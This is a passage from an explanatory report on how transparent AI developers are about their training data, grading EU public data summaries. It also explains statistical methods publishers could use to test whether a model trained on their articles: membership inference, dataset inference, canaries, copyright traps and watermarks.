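| Bielik, SpeakLeash (Poland) | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
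| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The Phi-4 document followed the template's structure but was not labeled a public summary, so the researchers were unsure whether Microsoft meant it as one. Microsoft left out whole sections. In response to the question of whether it had used public data, the company wrote that it complies with laws on personal information.

The researchers graded the quality of the documents without comparing them with the training data, so a false summary could earn an A if it were clear and complete. Because one researcher scored each document and the other reviewed the scores, their agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are reliable than agreement between two independent graders would be. They also counted optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who volunteer more, so a middling grade doesn't by itself show a breach of the law.

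The kinds of data a developer uses also affect the grade. SmolLM3 and Apertus scored 100 per cent for transparency about crawling, partly because their developers ran no crawlers and had little to explain. Bria AI trains only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. Some of the gap in grades between small open projects and the largest companies may therefore come from the companies' more complicated data.

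The largest developers began publishing summaries as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that the average grade was mostly C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No provider had listed the domains it crawled, although the template requires a list. Some, including Mistral, had not named their crawlers, so site owners could not recognise or block them. Most mentioned Common Crawl but not the version, so nobody can check which copy of a page they used. The wording was often evasive. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did.

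By December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them, according to its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*.

| Grade | Summaries with this grade for transparency | Summaries with this grade for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A or A+ | 6 | 7 |
| B or B+ | 9 | 4 |
| C or C+ | 46 | 26 |
| D or D+ | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

Pleias, which trained its models on Common Corpus, received the only A+ in both columns. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness. xAI, which is fighting disclosure in California, got a C for both of its EU summaries, the same as Google and slightly better than those three.

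The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none. They include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 14 Google models. The lab calls this analysis preliminary, and the number may be too high. The Commission lets one summary cover several models with the same training data, and a modified version of a published model needs to report only the additional data. GPT-5.6 Sol may not need its own summary if it builds on GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one. The lab is not sure why OpenAI published a summary for only one of the two. It plans to treat such models separately in future assessments because it thinks both pose systemic risks under the Act.

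Developers have said little about the grades in public. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a January Euractiv report that Google and OpenAI were still working out what the law required and that Mistral did not reply. All three have since published summaries. The Apertus team met the researchers, acknowledged the problems they had found and promised to fix them in its next summary. The Commission had questioned earlier disclosures as too vague, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. The AI Office is now investigating whether developers comply with the summary duty. It sent its first formal requests for information in August, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that these also covered copyright.

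### Does disclosure make enforcement possible?

Supporters of these laws argue, plausibly, that rights holders can't enforce their rights without knowing what data developers used. But disclosure helps only if developers publish a summary that is true, is specific enough and gives rights holders a way to act.

The existence of summaries is the condition that has improved most. The lab found five in January, 39 in early August and 80 in December. More models have come out since January, and the researchers have become better at searching, but a deadline backed by fines probably explains much of the increase. Summaries are still hard to find because there is no official register. The lab found some only by accident, and OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend a central portal run by the AI Office,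 which would be a cheap improvement.

It is much harder to know whether a summary is true. Maynard points out that developers write all the statements themselves and nobody outside confirms them. But publishers could test some statements about crawlers. If a company states in its summary that its crawlers respect robots.txt, and a publisher's log shows the company's verified crawler opening forbidden pages, the publisher has evidence that the statement is false. The same applies if the crawler visits after the stated end of collection and the company trains on the pages. These checks work only when a crawler identifies itself. If a company also runs a disguised crawler and leaves it out of the summary, the publisher has no name to look up.

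Most summaries are not specific enough, and their most serious omission is the list of scraped domains. The lab cites Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic, whose summary contains no information on scraped domains. A list that followed the template would have included reddit.com, or its absence would have implied that Anthropic did not take much from the site. Either answer would be useful to Reddit, and a false one could embarrass Anthropic.

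A domain list would also help rights holders establish whether a developer had permission to collect their pages. Suppose a summary listed the newspaper's domain and a collection period from January 2024 to May 2026. If the newspaper had banned AI crawlers in robots.txt since 2023, it could show that the developer had collected its pages despite the ban, without having to identify any articles. If it had added the ban in 2025, the summary alone would not show whether the developer collected the pages before or after the ban.

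A publisher that finds its domain in a developer's summary could negotiate a licence or ask a court to order further disclosure. The Commission refers rights holders to Article 8 of the EU's directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, which lets courts order disclosure about the origin of infringing goods and services. Current summaries mostly leave rights holders without a match and with weaker options, such as blocking a named crawler in future or sending the developer a question that it is free to ignore.

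### Trade secrets and burden

xAI compares its data to the formula for Coca-Cola, while supporters of the California law compare disclosure to an ingredient label, according to Swift (2026), in *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance*. The ingredient label is the better comparison for what the laws currently demand. A company's filtering rules and the proportions of its mix could well help a competitor, but neither law explicitly requires the proportions, and the EU template does not require the filtering rules. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a group that supports the law, also objects in CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI wants to treat material it obtained from other people as its own secret. That objection isn't decisive, since a careful selection of other people's texts can have commercial value of its own.

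The secrecy argument is stronger against publishing a long list of crawled domains, which could show competitors where to find unusual data. Developers could avoid most of that problem by answering individual requests. A site owner who proved control of a domain could ask whether the developer had trained on its content, and competitors would learn nothing about other sites. The Commission already recommends such answers. Making them compulsory would help the poet with thirty pages more than a longer public list would. These answers wouldn't cover bought datasets unless developers required sellers to supply the original web addresses.

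Other critics think the EU conceded too much. Open Future, which had proposed its own template, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office replaced exact figures for dataset size and composition with broad ranges. In *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025), the European Federation of Journalists calls for more detailed disclosure to support copyright enforcement. Exact sizes would help researchers compare models, but an author who wants to know whether a developer copied her site would benefit more from a complete list of domains.

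The objection that disclosure is too burdensome is weak for new models. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), in Tech Policy Press, argues that if small labs can publish good summaries, well-funded ones can too. The comparison isn't quite fair because small labs often use simpler data, but a company that obeys robots.txt has to know which site each page comes from, and ranking those sites by amount of text is routine. Older models are a better case for leniency, since their makers may never have kept the records. The EU rules allow for this by letting developers of models released before August 2025 state and justify gaps in their summaries.

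### Contents without reasons

Orr objects that knowing what a dataset contains tells people little about why its makers chose those contents, and so little about how to contest the choice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own crawlers, for example, but outsiders don't know how those crawlers find new pages or which ones they collect first. Research on web crawling suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. A complete list of domains would show which sites were collected but not how they were chosen.

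Orr's argument is convincing for questions of bias, but for provenance the list has to come first. An author who doesn't know whether a developer used her work gains little from an explanation of how the company ranks websites, and developers could write such explanations as vaguely as they now write summaries. The developer's reasons matter more once a publisher has a match. If the newspaper's domain appears on a list despite its ban, a court will want to know whether the crawler malfunctioned or someone chose to use a proxy service after the site blocked the company. Internal messages like those in *Bartz* could answer that, but neither the EU template nor the California law requires developers to publish them.

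## Membership inference as an audit tool

A publisher that learns nothing useful from a developer's summary can still test the model with membership inference, which needs only the model's output on the publisher's articles. Researchers call a text in the training data a member and any other text a non-member. They call the tests attacks because much of the work comes from privacy research, where the concern is that a stranger could learn whether a model was trained on, say, a patient's record.

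### A hypothesis test about one text

The null hypothesis is that the developer trained model f without text x. The auditor chooses a test statistic T(f, x), a number calculated from the model's output on the text, and a rejection region S, the values that would be surprising for a text the model had never seen. If T(f, x) falls in S, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis and flags the text. Two probabilities describe how good the test is:

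false positive rate = P(T(f, x) is in S | f trained without x)

true positive rate = P(T(f, x) is in S | f trained with x)

Zhang and colleagues make these definitions precise with a thought experiment. A developer collects a dataset that contains the text, flips a coin to decide whether to delete the text, and then trains the model. The false positive rate is the share of models trained without the text that the auditor would flag as trained on it. The models differ because training is partly random, for instance in the order of the data.

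A wider rejection region catches more members but also flags more non-members. The AUC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, summarises this trade-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. When the test is used to support an accusation, the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 1 per cent, matters more. A test can have a respectable AUC and still catch almost no members at that rate.

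### How the main tests score a text

The simplest statistic is the loss, or its exponential, called perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The auditor flags any text whose loss falls below a threshold. However, loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so a routine legal notice can have a low loss in a model that wasn't trained on it, and a dense physics paper can have a high loss in a model that was.

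Min-K% uses only the tokens that the model predicted worst:

Min-K%(x) = average of log P(token t | all tokens before t), over the K per cent of tokens with the lowest probabilities

In an invented ten-token sentence from a court report, eight ordinary tokens have a log-probability of −0.2 each, while a witness's surname and a sum of money have −6 each. The loss is 1.36, the perplexity is 3.9, and Min-K% with K = 20 is −6. If training on the article raised the log-probabilities of the surname and the sum to −3 each, the loss would fall to 0.76 and the perplexity to 2.1, and Min-K% would rise to −3. Min-K% leaves out the ordinary words because they are predictable whether or not the model has seen the article. It still can't distinguish a text the model has seen from one that is predictable throughout.

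A reference model helps with that problem. The auditor measures the same text in a similar model that never trained on it and compares the two losses, so that the difficulty of the text largely cancels out. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, does this with many reference models:

1. Train the reference models on similar data, with the text in about half of the training sets.
2. Measure the text's loss in every reference model.
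3. Fit one bell curve to the losses from models trained with the text, and another to the losses from models trained without it.
4. Measure the loss in the target model, and compare the heights of the two curves at that value.

LiRA score = p_with(loss in the target model) / p_without(loss in the target model)

Suppose the losses average 2.0 with the text and 2.2 without it, and both normal curves have a standard deviation of 0.1. A loss of 2.0 in the target model gives a score of e², or about 7.4, so that loss is about seven times as likely if the developer used the text as if it didn't.

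### What the tests achieve on single texts

LiRA takes too much compute for anyone to run against a production model. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, however, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran it at an unusually large scale, training more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights on parts of C4, a public web corpus. Each test used 128 reference models. When they trained the target models as usual, with one pass over an amount of data suited to the model's size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Repeated passes made texts easier to detect, and for a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

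The researchers also examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest, from a pool in which half the texts were members. Only 713 were members, so 29 per cent were false positives. Many individual classifications could also change if the researchers trained the model again with the data in a different order. It is unclear whether these results carry over to today's largest models. With a fixed amount of data, bigger models were easier to test, but developers usually train bigger models on more data.

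A more recent experiment comes closer to what a court would want to know. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents on source, length and difficulty, then added one document from each pair, chosen at random, to the training data. The institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order except for the inserted documents, shows how the model would have behaved without them.

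Their main results concern 4,832 pairs in which neither document had appeared in the earlier training data and the model saw the inserted one once. That single exposure made each token of a document about 2 per cent more probable on average, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85 per cent of pairs. But the effect varies so much between documents that it rarely identifies an individual training document. Even with the institute's run as a reference, the AUC was 0.767, and the test identified 3.8 per cent of members at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. A version that allows for the noise in each document's score identified 8.8 per cent. Without a reference model, the loss and Min-K% were barely better than chance, with AUCs of 0.519 and 0.527.

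Some kinds of text are much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each kind of document, the test detected 52 per cent of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but only 5.5 per cent of scientific papers. Repetition also makes a text easier to detect. The detection rate for papers was 41 per cent after four exposures and 79 per cent after eight, although each figure is based on only about a hundred pairs. An article reposted on dozens of sites is therefore a much better candidate for testing than a page that exists in one place.

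These experiments all need token probabilities. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, devised a test that needs only a model's generated text. They gave the model the first half of a text, sampled 50 or 100 continuations, and calculated how much of the real second half consisted of word sequences that also appeared in each continuation. They usually kept the highest score, reasoning that a model is unlikely to reproduce an unseen ending by luck.

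On a set of books, the test reached AUCs of 0.84 to 0.91 for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. But the presumed members were famous books and the non-members had come out after 2023, so the AUCs may partly reflect fame. The choice of non-members also strongly affected the results on Wikipedia articles. With pre-2017 articles as members and articles from after March 2024 as non-members, the AUC for GPT-4 was 0.84. When the researchers instead compared old and new versions of the same article, it fell to 0.57. Differences in topic and date probably explain much of the higher figure. The lower figure may understate how well the test works, because a model that has learned the old version could also complete much of the new one.

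### Why most flagged articles can be innocent

Suppose the newspaper tests 10,000 articles, and the developer trained on 500 of them. The test has a true positive rate of 10 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, in line with the results above. It correctly flags 500 × 0.10 = 50 articles and wrongly flags 9,500 × 0.01 = 95. Only 34 per cent of the flagged articles were in the training data.

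The test did provide evidence. A flag multiplies the odds that the developer used an article by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, here by 10. But the odds started at 1 to 19, so they end at only 10 to 19. The result depends heavily on how many articles the developer used:

| Articles used, out of 10,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
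| 20 | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| 500 | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 50 | 91% |

An auditor doesn't know the number in the first column, so other evidence matters a great deal. If the newspaper's log shows that a verified training crawler fetched most of the archive, the starting odds of membership are much higher and the same flag is more likely to be correct.

The newspaper may also care more about whether the developer used its archive at all than about individual articles. If the developer had used none of it, the test would flag about 100 articles by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10. A count of 145 is more than four standard deviations higher, which would be very strong evidence that the developer used some of the archive if the errors were independent and the false positive rate really were 1 per cent. At a true rate of 1.5 per cent, the test would flag about 150 articles even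 if the developer had used none of them.

### Testing a whole archive

Dataset inference is the name for tests that ask whether a developer trained on a collection. The auditor compares the scores of the collection with those of similar texts that were not in the training data. Pooling many documents averages out the noise that makes a single verdict unreliable. If an inserted document exceeds its matched partner by d standard deviations on average, a test at the 5 per cent level has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with about this many pairs:

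number of pairs ≈ (2.49 / d)²

The 2.49 is the sum of the 1.64 standard errors needed to clear the 5 per cent threshold and the further 0.84 needed to clear it four times out of five. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, d was 0.71, so 13 pairs were enough. With a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, the test needed 14. When the only reference was the published version of the model from before the last stage of training, d fell to 0.27 and the test needed 87 pairs, which is still a small number for an archive of thousands of articles.

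But a larger sample doesn't correct a systematic difference between the two groups. Scientific papers made up 90 per cent of the inserted text, and the model became better at predicting even papers that the researchers had never inserted. Log-probability per token rose by 0.042 for those papers, more than the 0.023 gained from training on a specific paper. When the researchers compared 13 unused papers with unused Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 per cent of trials. A publisher could make the same mistake by comparing its court reports with another publisher's recipes.

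### A framework for documents, collections and subsets

*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, which Niu, Ge and Huang published in November 2026, presents a method that tests both single documents and whole collections and lists suspicious documents. The method divides each document into chunks and calculates several statistics for each one, including perplexity and Min-K%. A formula fitted to documents whose membership the auditor already knows combines these statistics into a single score. The method then gives extra weight to the few chunks with the strongest evidence, because a model may memorize only a few passages of a long document.

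To turn a document's score into a probability, the auditor scores n calibration documents, which are known non-members:

p = (1 + number of calibration documents that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

With 99 calibration documents, the smallest possible p is 0.01. For a whole collection, the framework measures how far the distribution of its scores lies from that of the calibration documents. If U and U′ are scores from the collection and V and V′ are scores from the calibration set, the distance is

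2 · E|U − V| − E|U − U′| − E|V − V′|

where E stands for the average. The distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The auditor then shuffles the labels many times to see how often chance alone produces a distance as large as the real one.

To list suspicious documents, the auditor sorts all m documents by increasing p and finds the largest rank r for which p ≤ (r/m) · q. Flagging the first r documents keeps the expected share of false accusations on the list at or below q. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) argues for controlling a similar quantity, because a good true positive rate at a low false positive rate describes average performance and guarantees nothing about an individual accusation. This control shortens the list and requires a larger calibration set. Flagging 50 of the newspaper's 10,000 articles with q = 10 per cent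 requires each to have a p of at most 0.0005, which is impossible with fewer than 1,999 calibration documents.

The researchers ran four case studies. The one on books tested only single documents, and the table gives the results of the other three. In the last two columns, half of the documents in each collection were members.

| Data and model | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Collections of 30 to 100 documents detected | Members named on the list |
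|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers in pretraining, Pythia-6.9B | 0.755 | 15.6% | About 75% to 100% | Under 10% |
| Synthetic educational texts in fine-tuning, Pythia-2.8B | 0.848 | 15.2% | 97% to 100% | Under a third |
| Medical questions and answers in fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.970 | 53.5% | 100% | About 75% |

The scientific papers are the closest match to a newspaper's articles, because developers mostly use such articles in pretraining. Perplexity alone identified 4.2 per cent of those papers, so the framework is a considerable improvement. But even when every paper in a collection was a member, the list named only 11 to 13 per cent of them. Most of the results in the other two rows are better, probably because the fine-tuned models were trained on their data two or ten times.

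The error guarantees depend on exchangeability. Roughly, the calibration documents and the disputed documents that the developer did not use must be so alike that swapping them would not change the probabilities of their scores. Under the framework, if the real probabilities differ from exchangeable ones by at most δ, every error bound rises by at most δ. For a test set to a 1 per cent false positive rate with δ = 0.05, the guaranteed limit rises to 6 per cent, which in the newspaper's case would allow 570 wrong flags. A small mismatch can be enough to push errors above the promised rate. When the researchers put more long answers into the medical calibration set, the share of wrong names rose above the promised 10 per cent in collections with few members.

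### The argument that no such test can prove training

Zhang and colleagues argue that membership inference can't provide a training data proof, evidence strong enough to convince a third party such as a judge that a model was trained on a text. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. An accusation is convincing only if the test rarely accuses developers who did not use the text, so the accuser must show that the false positive rate is low.
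2. The false positive rate describes models that never trained on the text.
3. Outsiders can't produce such models for a production system, because the training data and methods are secret and retraining would cost too much.
4. Accusers therefore estimate the rate from substitute texts, and the available substitutes differ from the disputed text in ways that affect its score.

A civil court may not need proof this strong when the test is offered alongside server logs and contracts, since it often asks only whether a claim is more likely true than not. But a judge still has to know roughly how often the test is wrong to give it any weight, and half a percentage point in the error rate made a large difference for the newspaper's 145 flags.

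Texts written after the model's training cutoff are the usual substitute because they are certainly non-members. They also mention people and events that the model has never encountered, so they tend to be harder to predict than older articles. A threshold based on them is too high, so older articles fall below it whether or not the developer used them. Banaei and colleagues report that on several published benchmarks, classifiers that did not use the model separated the supposed members from the non-members better than the best reported membership tests did.

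Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this problem. Zhang and colleagues discuss a study in which simple classifiers couldn't tell scientific papers from the month before the cutoff from those of the month after. But such a test covers only articles that appeared just before the cutoff. If the developer last crawled the newspaper's site a year earlier, the auditor would find nothing, even if the developer had used the entire older archive. Published cutoff dates can also be wrong, and some developers add later data without updating the date.

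Unpublished drafts seem to be a better comparison because they have the same author, subject and date as the finished article. *LLM Dataset Inference: Did you train on my dataset?* proposed using them this way. However, a finished article usually differs from its drafts in quality and structure, which alone may make it easier for a model to predict. Publication also leads other web pages to quote and discuss a text, as happened with Harry Potter. A model trained on such pages will assign the published version a higher probability than the drafts, even if the developer excluded the article itself.

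Even perfectly matched substitutes can give the wrong false positive rate for the disputed text, because the auditor has only one model. Zhang and colleagues imagine a disputed text on which half of all models have a low loss without having trained on it, while every other unseen text always has a high loss. A test calibrated on the other texts would appear to have a false positive rate of zero, but its real rate for the disputed text would be one half.

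### Does the 2026 framework answer it?

The framework avoids the problem of the single model by changing what is random. It treats the model as fixed and ranks the scores of the disputed documents among those of comparable non-members, much as Zhang and colleagues do in a rank test they consider sound for randomly chosen text. Its mathematics is correct, so the only remaining objection is about exchangeability, since it is unclear where an outsider would get comparable non-members.

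In the three case studies in the table, the researchers knew which texts were members. The scientific papers came from a public corpus with an official held-out portion, and the researchers chose which records to use for fine-tuning. For a production model, they suggest using texts written after its release as non-members, and older Wikipedia articles and widely used corpora as likely members. The two groups would then again differ in date. The bound with δ describes the effect on the audit, but the auditor can't calculate it, because measuring δ would require scores for the disputed articles from a model that was not trained on them.

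The framework overcomes the objection in one realistic situation, when a court or regulator makes the developer set aside a random sample of its data before training or identify documents that it excluded at random. The calibration documents would then be comparable by design. For the newspaper, they would ideally include some of its own articles. The objection still stands for an outsider who has only a closed model.

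Calibrating a membership inference test on a broad sample isn't enough. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) illustrates this with a hypothetical trial. An auditor gives the judge a list of suspected members and evidence that the test has a low false positive rate on a general dataset. The developer responds with new items that closely resemble the listed ones and that everyone agrees were not in the training data, and the test flags many of them too. In experiments with image classifiers, the false positive rate on such lookalikes was up to several thousand times higher than on the whole dataset. Rezaei and Liu compare this to forensic firearm matching, where the measured error rate rose from 0.02 to 1.5 per cent once studies no longer guaranteed that the right gun was among the candidates. They conclude that membership inference can help guide an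 investigation but shouldn't be the only basis for a verdict.

### When the model has seen a copy

Reposts are the most important near-duplicates on the web. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose 200 news texts that had syndicated or lightly edited versions in CC-News, a public corpus of news articles. They fine-tuned 128 copies of a model with 2.8 billion weights on different selections of these texts and versions. They calibrated LiRA in the usual way, on models that had seen neither the text nor any version of it. When they applied it to models that had seen only another version, at a nominal false positive rate of 1 per cent, it wrongly flagged 99.7 per cent of the absent texts as training data.

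Removing near-copies from the training data didn't stop membership tests from flagging texts that weren't in it. The researchers deleted versions that shared at least 80 per cent of their five-token sequences, retrained the models and ran a simpler test based on the loss, with the false positive rate set at 5 per cent. The test still flagged 92 to 99 per cent of the absent texts when less similar versions remained in the training data. It flagged only 10 per cent when the remaining versions were paraphrases with different wording. Fine-tuning on a small collection leaves stronger traces than pretraining, so the rates would be lower for a web-scale model, but similar versions could still cause the same error.

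A membership inference test can give a positive result for a newspaper's article when the model was trained only on a repost. Whether this is an error depends on the claim. A repost may contain nearly all of the article, so a copyright claim could succeed without the exact original. But the result doesn't support a claim that the developer copied the article from the newspaper's own site, against its robots.txt. Multiple copies make an article easier to detect, but they also make it harder to establish which copy the developer used.

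The auditor may also test a different version of the text from the one used in training. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers as LaTeX, the code used to typeset them, and then tested the model on text extracted from the PDFs. The average effect was about 35 per cent as large. A newspaper might similarly miss articles that the developer used if it tests the text in its editorial database but the developer trained on the scraped web page.

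### What better access changes

| What the auditor receives | What becomes possible | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers only | N-gram coverage | False positive rate; texts the model knows but doesn't reproduce |
| Token probabilities | Loss and Min-K%, averaged over an archive | False positive rate, unless there are comparable non-members |
| The version of the model from before fine-tuning | A close reference model for testing the fine-tuning data | Whether the developer had already used the text in pretraining |
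| Weights | Unlimited tests, including ones based on the model's internal layers | How much such tests would add; Banaei and colleagues did not try them |
| Known members and non-members, chosen at random | A fitted score and a false positive rate that the auditor can check | Individual articles that leave only a weak trace |
| The whole training recipe and data | New reference models trained without the disputed text | Little, but the auditor can now simply search the data |

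Token probabilities matter most for testing an archive, and a regulator could ask for them without seeing any trade secrets in the training data. Known members are even more useful, but only if the developer doesn't choose them. A developer could make the test miss almost everything by supplying unusual texts as members or easy ones as non-members, so the auditor or the court should do the sampling. If the developer lets the auditor sample freely from its complete data, a text search will usually show whether a text is present better than any statistic. Membership inference is therefore most useful when a developer has lost its records, or when an auditor suspects that the disclosed data is incomplete.

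### What a perfect test would settle

Even a membership inference test that never made a mistake and could tell an original from a reworded repost wouldn't show how the developer got the text. A newspaper using it could learn for certain that its article was in the training data, and might also learn the source. But if a declared crawler and a disguised one deliver the same words, any statistic T(f, x) computed from the model f and the text x has the same distribution. The same is true of licensed and unlicensed copies with identical wording.

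A positive result can still help the newspaper find out how the text was collected, because it gives a court or regulator a reason to demand the developer's crawl records and purchase contracts. If the developer's summary lists no private datasets and its crawler logs contain no visit to the newspaper, an article confirmed to be in the training data needs another explanation, such as a public archive, a repost or an undisclosed supplier.

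## Canaries, watermarks and extraction as proof of training

Membership inference is weak evidence because outsiders can't produce the comparison they need, a version of the model that never trained on the disputed text. A publisher can avoid this problem by adding something random to its pages before anyone crawls them. Suppose the newspaper's software draws a nine-digit number for an article, say 456-844-200, and hides it in the page's code. Researchers call a random string planted like this a canary. The software was equally likely to draw any of a billion numbers, so the unused ones are ideal comparison texts. They differ from the real number only by chance, whereas later articles and unpublished drafts differ from the published article in other ways.

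### The rank test

Zhang and colleagues describe how an auditor would use a canary:

1. Before publication, the publisher draws a canary x at random from a set X of possible canaries.
2. When the model comes out, the auditor measures its loss on every canary in X and sorts them from the lowest loss to the highest.
3. If x is among the k lowest, the auditor concludes that the developer trained on it.

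The test has a guaranteed limit on wrong accusations, where |X| is the number of possible canaries:

false positive rate ≤ k / |X|

To see why, take any model whose developer did not train on x. At most k canaries can hold the k lowest places in its ranking, however the model behaves. The draw had no effect on the model, so x is equally likely to be any canary in the set, and the probability that it is one of those k is at most k/|X|. This limit holds for every such model, so it also holds on average over all the models the developer might have trained.

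A nine-digit number has 10⁹ possible values. If the auditor flags a planted number only when its loss is among the ten lowest, the false positive rate is at most 10/10⁹, or 1 in 100 million. A newspaper that tested a different number in each of 10,000 articles should expect at most 0.0001 false positives, while a membership test with a false positive rate of 1 per cent could produce about 100. Scoring a billion numbers takes a lot of computation, but the auditor can score a random sample instead. If the planted number must have a lower loss than 999 randomly chosen unused numbers, the false positive rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

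The guarantee depends on two assumptions. One is that the publisher drew the canary at random before seeing the model. A publisher that chose it afterwards could pick whichever number ranked first. The publisher should therefore deposit a hash of the canary with an outsider before publication. The hash should also cover a long secret string, because otherwise anyone could find the number by hashing all billion candidates.

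The other assumption is that the canary has no influence on anything else in the training data. The name Harry Potter violates this assumption because thousands of other pages discuss it. A meaningless number in a page's code is less likely to spread because few people will ever notice it, but a site that reposts the article may copy the number too. A hit would then still show that the developer trained on a copy of the newspaper's page, but not that the developer took the copy from the newspaper.

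The limit covers only false accusations. The test's chance of catching a developer that did use the canary depends on how well models memorise planted text.

### Copyright traps

Mapmakers used to add streets that don't exist, so that anyone who copied the map would copy the mistake. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried the same idea on a language model by planting made-up passages in 7,500 public-domain books. The books were a tiny part of the 3 trillion tokens used to train the model, which had 1.3 billion weights and handled English and French. Each book had its own passage, repeated up to 1,000 times, and the model trained on the books twice. On untouched books, two existing membership tests barely beat chance, with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52.

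The table gives the AUC for distinguishing the planted passages from similar unused ones. The test divided the model's loss on a passage by another model's loss on the same passage.

| Length of the trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

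Only the longest and most repeated traps worked reasonably well. A thousand copies of a 100-token passage come to 100,000 tokens, about the length of the average book in the experiment. The AUC for these traps rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable passages to 0.8 for the least predictable. If the scores follow bell curves, the formula for testing an archive suggests that 14 traps of the strongest kind, each paired with an unused passage, would together usually be enough to show that a developer had used the archive.

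A newspaper could put the same trap in a thousand articles, since it can't repeat a passage a thousand times in one. It could also hide the trap from readers. Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible part of a web page, and Apache Nutch, a crawler that Common Crawl also uses, collected it. Ordinary quality filters didn't affect the traps.

Deduplication is a bigger threat. Removing whole duplicate documents leaves a trap in place, but some developers, including the Olmo 3 team, also remove repeated passages, and a passage that occurs a thousand times is easy to find. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting many slightly different versions of one trap, which software that looks for exact repeats would miss.

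### Watermarks, invented facts and invisible marks

A data watermark spreads the random signal over ordinary words. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and software that writes or rewrites the publisher's text slightly favours the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference, and the auditor uses the key to count the green words in its output. If half the vocabulary is green, unrelated text should contain about as many green words as red ones, and a standard statistical test gives the probability that an excess of green words at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance.

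According to Zhang and colleagues, training on watermarked text can be detected with high confidence when as little as 5 per cent of the training text carries the watermark. But 5 per cent of the Olmo 3 corpus would be almost 300 billion tokens, far more than any newspaper has published. The method is therefore more promising for fine-tuning, where datasets are small. A newspaper would also have to let software change its reporters' words, and a developer could remove the watermark by having another model paraphrase the text.

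Invented facts are easier to test, because the auditor can ask the model about a street or company that exists only in the publisher's text. They are the hardest to justify, since a newspaper can't print false information to catch scrapers. The rank test also requires an invented fact to be independent of the rest of the training data, and that independence is lost if other people believe the fact and repeat it.

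*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* describes a method, tested in 2025, that marks documents with invisible characters and leaves the visible text unchanged. Each mark consists of a cue and a reply, which go in alternating parts of a document. The auditor later gives the model a part that contains only the cue and checks whether the model produces the reply. The auditor needs only the model's answers, not its token probabilities.

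The researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on sets of 1,000 blog posts, poems or news articles, in which 40 or 60 documents carried the same mark. They detected 29 of 30 marks (96.7 per cent). In more than 100,000 attempts, the models never produced the reply linked to an unused mark. However, the rank test compared each real mark with only 99 unused ones, so it can only guarantee a false positive rate of at most 1 per cent. A stronger guarantee would require more unused marks.

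With only a handful of marked documents, the models almost never produced the reply. The rate rose steeply at around 30 to 60 marked documents, depending on the model and the kind of text, and levelled off at 75 per cent or more. Adding unmarked documents had no consistent effect, even when the marked ones made up only 0.25 per cent of the total.

The marks also survived six standard cleaning pipelines. But a developer who knows about them can easily delete all invisible characters, and rewriting the text with another model also removes the marks. Either step leads to missed detections rather than false accusations. The researchers don't claim the method works for pretraining, where a newspaper's articles would usually be used.

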